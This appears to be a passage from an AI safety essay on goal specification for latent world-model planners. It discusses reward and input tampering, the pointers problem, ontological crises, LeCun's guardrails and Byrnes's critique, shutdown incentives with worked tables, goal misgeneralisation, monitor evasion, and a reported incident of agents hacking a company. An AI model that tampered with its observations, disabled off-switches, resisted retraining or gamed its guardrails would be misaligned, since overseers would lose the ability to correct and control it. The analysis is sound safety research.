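In the tray example, let $u_q$ be 1 if the hidden variable "block in the tray" is true and 0 otherwise. The utility is then the probability that the block is in the tray. Putting the block there and looking might raise it to 0.98. Holding up a print reveals nothing about the tray, so a probability of 0.02 would stay at 0.02 as long as the model represents the print as a print.

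Hibbard works through two small examples. In one, a variable that the agent can observe directly keeps its value for four steps, then changes or stays the same at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable. By observing the variable, it can predict three steps out of four and has to guess the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It could also overwrite its own observations, but then it could no longer follow the variable and would average only 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

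This removes the incentive to fake observations, but only under certain assumptions. The agent's designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, for instance in words or with images. Some procedure must then match that description to a structure in the learned model, and it may find no match or several. Hibbard leaves the details of this procedure open. He also points out that in a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from continuing to observe it.

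The model must also be accurate about what matters. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

A latent planner follows only part of this proposal. It computes its score inside a learned model, but LeWorldModel's predictor learns to forecast the encoding of the next image, and the goal is also an encoded image. The planner does not isolate the variable for the block, so its score still measures how the scene will look.

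### Tampering with the input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two ways for an agent to corrupt its own reward. It can change the program that computes the reward, or it can feed that program false information. An agent whose goal is a photograph of a table could change the program by replacing the photograph with a picture of the table as it already is, or feed it false information by holding a print of the goal photograph up to the camera.

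False information is hard to define, because an agent changes what its camera sees whenever it moves. Everitt and colleagues look at the relationship between the observation and the features that matter for the task. Some variation is acceptable, such as when a robot turns its head, but the agent tampers with its input when it pushes this relationship outside the range the designer intended. Putting a picture in front of the lens counts as tampering, even though the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it.

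In their example, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. Stepping on a particular square adds a false diamond to its view, as if it had taped a small picture to the lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with false diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

An agent that needs its camera to navigate has some reason to keep the view clear. It loses that reason if a separate camera supplies the reward, because it can cover that camera and still see. Adding a second camera to check for success could therefore make tampering more attractive, unless the agent can't reach the second camera.

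Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's idea as a "belief-based reward", which depends on the agent's internal estimate of the situation. They find two further difficulties. One is that the estimate contains only what the agent's history reveals. A model does not need to represent a crack in the underside of the block to predict camera images if no image will ever show the crack.

The same numbers can also mean different things in different models. One model might represent 90% confidence that the block is in the tray as $(0.9, 0.1)$, while a retrained model represents it as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If the reward function stays the same, the agent will then pursue the opposite outcome. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to prevent the retraining. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no such reason if it plans as though it would always use its current model, provided the reward function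 is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Latent planners face a simple version of this problem. If an engineer stores $z_g$ and then retrains the encoder, the stored numbers may represent a different scene. The engineer can fix this by encoding the photograph again.

### People's concepts and the agent's concepts

The agent's model may also lack a variable for what the user wants. Suppose the user asks for a clean cup, meaning one without harmful bacteria. A model trained on camera images may distinguish stained cups from unstained ones, but it is unlikely to represent bacteria, which the images don't show.

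Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, makes a general argument about this, which starts from four premises:

1. People's values depend on the whole world, including parts they will never see. Someone can care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet.
2. People represent the world in terms of things such as trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. Their values are a function of these inferred variables.
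3. People care about the true values of the variables, not about their own estimates. Tricking someone into believing that a stranger is happy doesn't make the stranger happy.
4. Some of the variables may correspond to nothing in the world or in an AI system's model. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts.

To serve such a person, an AI system has to identify which features of the world, or of its own model, correspond to the variables in the person's model. This is the pointers problem. According to Wentworth, a system that adopts the person's model also adopts the person's mistakes and predicts badly, but if it uses its own model, the things the person values may not be defined there.

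A system that shows people images of possible worlds and asks which they prefer still has this problem. People will rank a world with a genocide in a distant country as highly as one without it if the images don't show the genocide. If they rank a world low only when its news broadcasts show mass graves, the system may learn that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

In a later review of the post, Wentworth explains how the idea came about. You could pay somebody to engrave your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system. If they left your name off, you might never find out, but you would still care. So sometimes people can never learn whether they got what they wanted, rather than just learning it late.

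Wentworth took the problem's name from Abram Demski, who has since divided it into several parts. Two of these are that people can't fully work out what their own values imply, and that an AI system might change people's values to make them easier to satisfy. Demski uses depression to illustrate the mismatch between people's models and the system's. People treat depression as a single condition, but it may be a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. A system that models only the symptoms has no variable for depression. It shouldn't try to convince people that depression has been cured, or return to their cruder model.

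Demski suggests that people should instead have good reason to believe that the system's estimates track what they care about, perhaps better than their own estimates do. Patients trust an expert psychiatrist in this way without sharing the psychiatrist's understanding. This differs from translating directly between two models, because people judge what counts as an improvement by their own standards.

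### Would a good model share our concepts?

One reply to the pointers problem is that ghosts are a special case. A person who stops believing in ghosts still wants to protect their family, because most of their values never depended on ghosts. The case is harder for someone whose ideas of honesty and duty all rest on pleasing dead ancestors. That person would need to think carefully about what to value next, and might not want a machine to treat their first reaction as final.

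A system can represent a concept accurately without pursuing it, so it is not enough to reply that a capable system will understand what people mean by "clean". Suppose a system earns a reward each time a user presses a button to approve a cup. It may understand what the user means by "clean" and still hand over a cup that only looks clean. Its designers need a way to connect the concept to the objective.

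The most hopeful view, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that good models converge on shared concepts because those concepts are useful for prediction. Wentworth gives the example that even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree reveals something about others. The hypothesis suggests that a block's position should be easier to point to than cleanliness, because a model must track where the block is to predict the effects of pushes well.

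*The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that matching concepts might exist but be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept may be good enough for prediction but still be a poor target for a planner, because the planner searches for whatever scores highest, including unusual cases where the agent's concept differs from the user's.

### When the agent revises its model

Even if a goal matches something in the agent's model today, further learning may replace that model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent trained in classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms.

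De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. If $U$ gives the value of each old state and $\phi$ maps new states to old ones, then $U \circ \phi$ gives the value of each new state. The map can also send one new state to several old states with different probabilities. De Blanc chooses $\phi$ and a second map in the opposite direction so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible.

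In de Blanc's example, an agent believes its corridor has four places, then discovers that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. A computer search found a map that matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the new middle place with the old second and third places, with a probability of about one half each. The table shows what this map implies for two possible goals. The first is de Blanc's, and the second follows from his numbers.

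| Old goal | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the third of the four places | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal stays the same, while the second becomes slightly blurred. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. A review published with Wentworth's post suggests a similar approach for people, who also revise their beliefs. This approach would define their values on one basic model and require every more detailed hypothesis to come with a map back to that model.

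A goal defined on observations avoids the crisis, because the agent's camera stays the same when its model changes, and the new encoder can process the user's photograph. De Blanc rejects this solution for artificial agents in general, because observations are only a proxy for what people want and an agent may manipulate them. The designer therefore has to choose between a goal that is easier to fake and one that may lose its meaning when the model changes.

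### Pointing the search at a concept

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes a direct way to give a trained system a goal. It relies on interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent:

1. Find the system's internal concept for what people want it to pursue.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a target.
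3. Set that search to pursue the concept.

The plan assumes that the system has a suitable concept and that its search can accept a new target. If both are true, the plan would remove the risk that training leaves the system with an objective nobody chose, but people would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

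LeWorldModel's planner is a small working version of the third step. Maes and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed during planning, so replacing $z_g$ in the planning cost with the encoding of another photograph gives the same search a new target. They skip the first step because $z_g$ represents an entire scene rather than a concept, and they don't need the second because they wrote the search themselves.

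To aim at a concept, a designer could fit a simple formula $W$, known as a linear probe, that recovers the block's position from the latent state, and then minimise

$$C = \lVert W\hat z_H - x_g \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan and $x_g$ is a position in the tray. The arm's pose and the lighting would then matter much less. Singh's planning cost for Two-Room, based on recovered positions, worked this way and greatly improved the planner's success. It shows that a planner can pursue a concept found in its model, but Singh needed the true positions to find the concept.

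In a discussion of the proposal, one commenter doubted that a search would work well with a new goal. A chess program relies on rules of thumb for judging who is winning, which are little help if its goal becomes keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth largely accepted this for specialised systems, but argued that most of the danger comes from general ones. Another commenter raised a similar doubt, and Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance can guide the search for any destination.

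LeWorldModel's planner starts from random guesses, so learned habits don't bias its starting point. Planners that start from learned guesses, such as SAGE, can reach more distant goals, but their guesses may be poor for kinds of goals missing from their training recordings.

### What probes find in the latent state

Probes show that small world models represent some of the things people care about. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues compared the true values of these things with estimates from a linear probe and a small neural network. The table gives the correlations.

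| Quantity | Linear probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the agent | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Position of the block | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Angle of the block | 0.902 | 0.990 |

The angle is harder to recover with a linear formula, especially from *Fast LeWorldModel*. A small network, however, recovers it more accurately from *Fast LeWorldModel* than from *LeWorldModel*. A designer who wanted to use the angle as a target would therefore do better with the network, but the planner would have more opportunities to find states that the network misreads.

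These correlations come from ordinary images of the task. We can work out without a test what happens in LeWorldModel when the print is in front of the lens. If the pixels match those of the goal photograph, the latent state matches too, and the probe gives the position of a block in the tray, wherever the real block is. A successful probe therefore shows that the latent state tracks the block under normal conditions, but not that it would still do so if the agent interfered with the camera.

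A learned model may omit other properties altogether. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A linear probe explained 50% of the variation in stiffness when the model both received touch readings and had to predict them, but none when it only received them. The researchers found the same pattern for force in recordings from real robots. The properties designers can refer to when setting a goal therefore depend on what they trained the model to predict.

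A probe can also read a quantity accurately from a model whose predictions use it wrongly. Objects with more drag glide a shorter distance. One model predicted the opposite, even though a probe could read a gliding object's drag from it almost perfectly. A linear probe read drag much less accurately from another model, but that model's predicted glide distance decreased with drag at almost the correct rate. A planner relies on these predictions, so before using a concept as a target, designers also need to check that the model correctly predicts how actions change it.

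## Would an agent that plans towards a given goal be easier to control?

An engineer can give LeWorldModel's planner a new task by replacing one list of numbers, the encoded goal image. Anyone can also look up what the planner is minimising, because its designers wrote the formula. A trained policy has no such formula, only weights that produce actions. Yann LeCun, who proposed the joint-embedding approach behind LeWorldModel, thinks AI systems built around a planner could be controllable by design even when they become very capable.

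### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an agent made of separate modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor searches for good actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those predictions. Part of the cost is intrinsic, meaning the designer fixes it and training can't change it. The other part is a critic, a network trained to predict future intrinsic cost. A configurator adjusts the other modules for each task.

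In a later lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun divided what the planner minimises into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, fixed terms that are there for safety. The planner applies the guardrails to every predicted state on the way and not just to the last one. With a weight $\lambda_k$ for each guardrail $G_k$, we can write this as

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(\hat z_N) + \sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_k \lambda_k\, G_k(\hat z_t).$$

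Scoring the whole route catches damage that the final image doesn't show. Suppose the arm can put the red block exactly in place, at a task cost of 0, by a route that knocks over a cup and then stands it up again. If a guardrail adds 8 for each step the cup is on its side, and the cup is down for two steps, the route's total cost is 16. The planner would instead choose a detour that avoids the cup but leaves the block slightly off centre, at a total cost of 0.5.

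If the detour had a task cost of 20, though, the planner would go back to knocking over the cup. A strict limit would reject every plan with a toppled cup, however high the task cost of the detour. LeCun's lecture describes minimising the objectives together. *Real World. Real Intelligence*, from AMI Labs, the company he has since founded to build these systems, describes planning actions "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds more like a limit. Designers of any working system would have to choose between these approaches, because a weighted sum can allow any violation if the task is valuable enough.

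LeCun repeated the design in an April 2026 lecture, *World Models*, with guardrails at several levels of planning. On a trip from New York to Paris, for example, the upper level plans to get to the airport, the lower level plans how to hail a taxi, and each has its own guardrails. He contrasted this with agents built on language models, which he said go straight from a situation to an action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

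The forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that because the agent plans explicitly, operators who understand the world model's hidden states could check a plan for catastrophic outcomes before the agent carries it out. The post predicts that safety will depend mostly on how much power deployers give the agent, how far ahead they let it plan and how well they check its plans. It also predicts that these checks will need more and more resources, perhaps ten times as many for each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example).

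All of this depends on guardrails that work. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun considers two essential, submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple ones such as not running people over. A designer can at least begin to write the simple ones as functions of predicted positions, but it is much less clear what function would compute empathy.

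### Byrnes's objection

The best-developed criticism concerns the intrinsic cost and comes from Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes accepts that an agent of this kind might be made safe, but argues that nobody knows what code to put in that function.

Byrnes begins with drives that LeCun suggested, including hunger, pain and curiosity. For a robot, hunger could mean a low battery. If the robot predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them to, or better, to arrange things so that it can recharge without asking. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives, since people might cause the robot pain or fail to satisfy its curiosity. Byrnes thinks removing these drives wouldn't be enough. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful motive, such as wanting to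 design a better solar cell, also gives it reasons to gain resources and keep running.

Byrnes argues that many people make good colleagues despite their selfish drives because they also have drives towards kindness, and that treating a sociopath well doesn't produce kindness in return. The next premise is therefore that no known cost function reliably makes an agent care about people. LeCun's paper only briefly mentions possibilities, such as an agent finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant.

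To test the idea, Byrnes turns those phrases into a procedure. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether it has human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the total, and the designers then freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost. A robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they deliriously thank it, would get the highest ratings on the first four questions and the lowest for pain. Byrnes argues that the design gives no strong reason to expect the robot not to do this, though without claiming that it necessarily would.

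The last premise is that both networks generalise well. The frozen network must correctly score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic must correctly predict the intrinsic cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner searches for whatever scores best, so the new situations these networks face are not a random sample. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own, and discovers a strange texture that gets an absurdly high score. The critic has the same weakness when the agent considers inventing a technology that would change the world in ways it has never seen.

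A guardrail that rarely misses a harmful plan can still fail when the planner searches through many of them. As a rough calculation, suppose a planner considers 1,000 harmful plans that would score better than any safe one if the guardrail missed them, and the guardrail independently misses each with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that it misses at least one is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. This is another case of model exploitation, except that the planner exploits an error in the cost instead of the prediction.

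Byrnes's objection is aimed at an agent that minimises a built-in cost over a long life. Its first premise hardly applies to LeWorldModel, which has no hunger, critic or lasting purpose. LEXA has curiosity, but not in the policy that pursues a user's goal. The third premise applies more widely, because planners with learned distances already favour plans for which those distances are wrong.

### Can safeguards answer it?

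LeCun treats control as an engineering problem. In the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents with AI agents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents did what people had asked of them, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them.

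That October, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that fine-tuning can't fully constrain a language model, but that a future objective-driven system could evaluate safety constraints before it acts. He admitted that this was not simple but considered it solvable by engineering, according to the Chinese news report 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). His remarks fit the interpretation of a commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, who thinks he is trying to put enough safeguards around a machine that people can recover when it behaves badly, rather than to give it the right values.

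The Hugging Face incident is evidence for both sides. A better sandbox would presumably have stopped the agents. But if they were doing what people had asked, then a stated task was not enough to keep them within bounds, and a planner given a task but missing a guardrail could go out of bounds in the same way.

One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's latent state, not raw video, which might make some tricks harder. Byrnes agreed that this could help, but thought it would make the labelling harder. A latent state may reflect how the agent is thinking about a scene as well as what is in it, so the same person could appear as physically comfortable or as psychologically distressed. The latent states also change as the agent learns, while the cost computed from them is supposed to stay fixed.

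Another commenter proposed training separate networks to translate latent states into text, and slowing changes to the world model so that people can keep up. At the higher levels of the model, that might mean little change over any five-year period. A further modification would monitor how much of a plan's appeal comes from helping people and how much from gaining power or resources, and reconfigure the agent if the share from power or resources is unusually high. Such a monitor could catch a crude attempt to secure a power supply. But it would still need to recognise real help, which Byrnes says nobody can specify. An agent able to alter its own parts could also alter the monitor.

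I would not expect these repairs to settle the matter for a highly autonomous agent.

They are ideas without code, and so are LeCun's guardrails for empathy and submission. But his approach looks reasonable for an arm that moves blocks on a table, since people can watch it fail, add a guardrail and try again. That cycle works only if people notice and survive the failures, and the two sides differ most on whether it will still work for much more capable systems. Byrnes fears that researchers will learn how to build a capable but indifferent agent before they learn how to build a kind one, so he wants the work on motivation done first.

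### Does a modest goal remove the reason to resist shutdown?

Byrnes's first premise relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to keep running and gain power. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a minimal example that Stuart Russell gave in a 2019 debate with LeCun and others. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A "human" may switch it off, and the agent has a button that disables that human. However small the chance of being switched off, the optimal policy is to press the button. The agent needs no survival instinct to do this, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

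Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved a more general result. Suppose a robot will end up permanently in one of four states, either switched off or in one of three rooms, and each state has a different reward. If the robot gives enough weight to the distant future, its best policy is to head for the state with the highest reward. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the states, so the robot has a reason to avoid the switch in the other 18.

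Their theorems extend this counting to any finite environment with a symmetry in which, roughly, the options behind one choice include a copy of the options behind another. For any reward function, shuffling its values among the states in every possible way produces at least as many versions that favour the choice with more options as versions that favour the other. The result concerns optimal policies, which training may not produce, and it counts reward functions regardless of which ones people would choose. If the robot plans towards a given goal, a user who wants it switched off can make that the goal.

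The implications of a more typical goal depend on how the designer scores it. Suppose the arm needs five steps to put the red block in the tray, and there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off before it finishes. The arm can disable the switch by spending one extra step at the start. Once the block is in the tray, there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody takes it out, unless the arm keeps people away.

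| Objective | Let people intervene | Prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal once and stop, $\gamma = 0.98$ | 0.895 | 0.886 |
| Reach the goal once and stop, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| Maximise the probability of having reached the goal | 0.99 | 1 |
| Keep the block in the tray, steps out of 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 |

With "reach once and stop", the extra step to disable the switch multiplies the value of success by $\gamma$, while leaving the switch alone multiplies it by 0.99. The arm therefore disables the switch only if $\gamma$ is above 0.99. Here the arm leaves the switch alone because it discounts delayed success, but it would disable the switch if the chance of interruption rose enough or the discount for the extra step shrank enough.

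An agent that maximises the probability of having reached the goal isn't penalised for delay, so it disables the switch for any gain in that probability, however small. It may also keep acting after it succeeds, because if its camera leaves a 2% doubt about the block, it always has a reason to check again. The goal "keep it so" gives by far the strongest incentive to disable the switch, since people can undo the result for as long as the task lasts.

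The same goal image therefore fits any of these objectives, so we can't tell from the image which one the agent has. The Push-T recordings used to train LeWorldModel don't show an off switch, so its planner can't favour plans that avoid one. But this protection depends on the model not having learned about off switches, and a model trained on broader data could lack it.

Counting being switched off as a success works for the agent that maximises probability, because both choices in the table then score 1 and it has no reason to touch the switch. But with a discount factor of 0.98, the agent would do best to switch itself off on the first step, for a score of 0.98. A guardrail that subtracts 1 for disabling the switch works for all the objectives in the table except the last, where it would have to subtract more than 901. The guardrail also has to recognise every way of interfering, including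 standing in front of the switch or talking somebody out of using it.

The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes one part of the general claim, namely that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take a necessary means to any goal it has. This may be right about rationality, but a planner can resist a change of goal without being rational in that sense. If it scores every future with its current cost function, a future in which it works on something else will usually score badly. The argument also doesn't remove the incentive to avoid shutdown.

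### When a policy learns a different goal

The agent discussed so far pursues the objective it was given, but a trained policy may not. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently.

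Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The reward was correct, since it was for the coin, but running to the right earned just as much during training. If the coin had been somewhere else in 2 of every 100 levels, a policy that always reached the right-hand end would still have collected at least 98% of the coins. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in more of the training levels, the agent missed it and went to the end less often.

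A goal-conditioned policy can go wrong in the same way even though it receives the goal as an input. If the arm is parked on the left in every practice image that shows the block in the tray, the policy may learn to park the arm on the left. In a more recent case, Bastankhah and colleagues' maze agent detoured to a patch of floor that nobody had asked it to reach but that shared the goal's representation, although the researchers had deliberately created the cause.

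A planner has an advantage because an engineer can check its written cost function for such a mistake before the robot moves. The advantage shrinks when the cost function is a learned network, which can pick up the same accidental correlation, and shrinks further when a policy proposes the plans. LeCun's design allows the agent to distil its plans into a policy that acts quickly without searching, and this policy could misgeneralise like any other. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* also suggests that the world model or the configurator could learn a hidden policy, depending on how the modules are trained.

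### A world model inside the policy

A policy may be harder to interpret than a planner, but it may still contain a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that we can recover this knowledge from its choices.

They assume a finite environment whose rules don't change, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth $n$ is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate $\delta$ achieves every goal $\psi$ up to that depth with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible:

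$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi').$$

The recovery method offers the agent a choice. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer, and its choice shows which it is more likely to manage. Measuring a probability requires more artificial goals. Suppose a push gets the block into the tray 70% of the time. We ask the agent to make ten such pushes, and to use its first action to bet either that at most $k$ will succeed or that more than $k$ will. The first bet wins 35% of the time at $k=6$ and 62% at $k=7$. A perfect agent therefore switches from the second bet to the first at $k=7$, which gives an estimate of 7 out of 10.

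For a true transition probability $P$ and an estimate $\hat P$, the error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. An agent that can manage long sequences of goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it fails fairly often. Rare events are an exception, since a small absolute error can be large relative to a tiny probability. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

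*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that the agent needs to be good only at goals that combine two sequences, which are far fewer than the original theorem required.

Someone inspecting a policy trained without an explicit world model therefore still has to ask what the agent knows. The theorem lets us recover how the agent's environment responds to actions, but not what the agent is trying to do. It assumes that the agent pursues the goal it is given, so it doesn't cover a policy that has learned a different one. In experiments, Richens and colleagues did recover accurate models from agents that badly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence. The method is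 harder to apply to a robot with a camera, because nobody has a list of the robot's states from which to write the bets.

Engineers don't need to question LeCun's kind of agent this way, because its world model is a separate part that they can run on its own. It is less certain that they can understand the result. One commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* thought this design would be extraordinarily hard to interpret, though others would be harder. With the decoder that Maes and colleagues trained for LeWorldModel, a small world model, an operator could already look at a picture of where a plan should end before letting the robot start. The picture would reveal a plan that the model predicts will end with the block on the floor, but not one that looks good only because the model is wrong, such as the robot's shortcut between the shelves.
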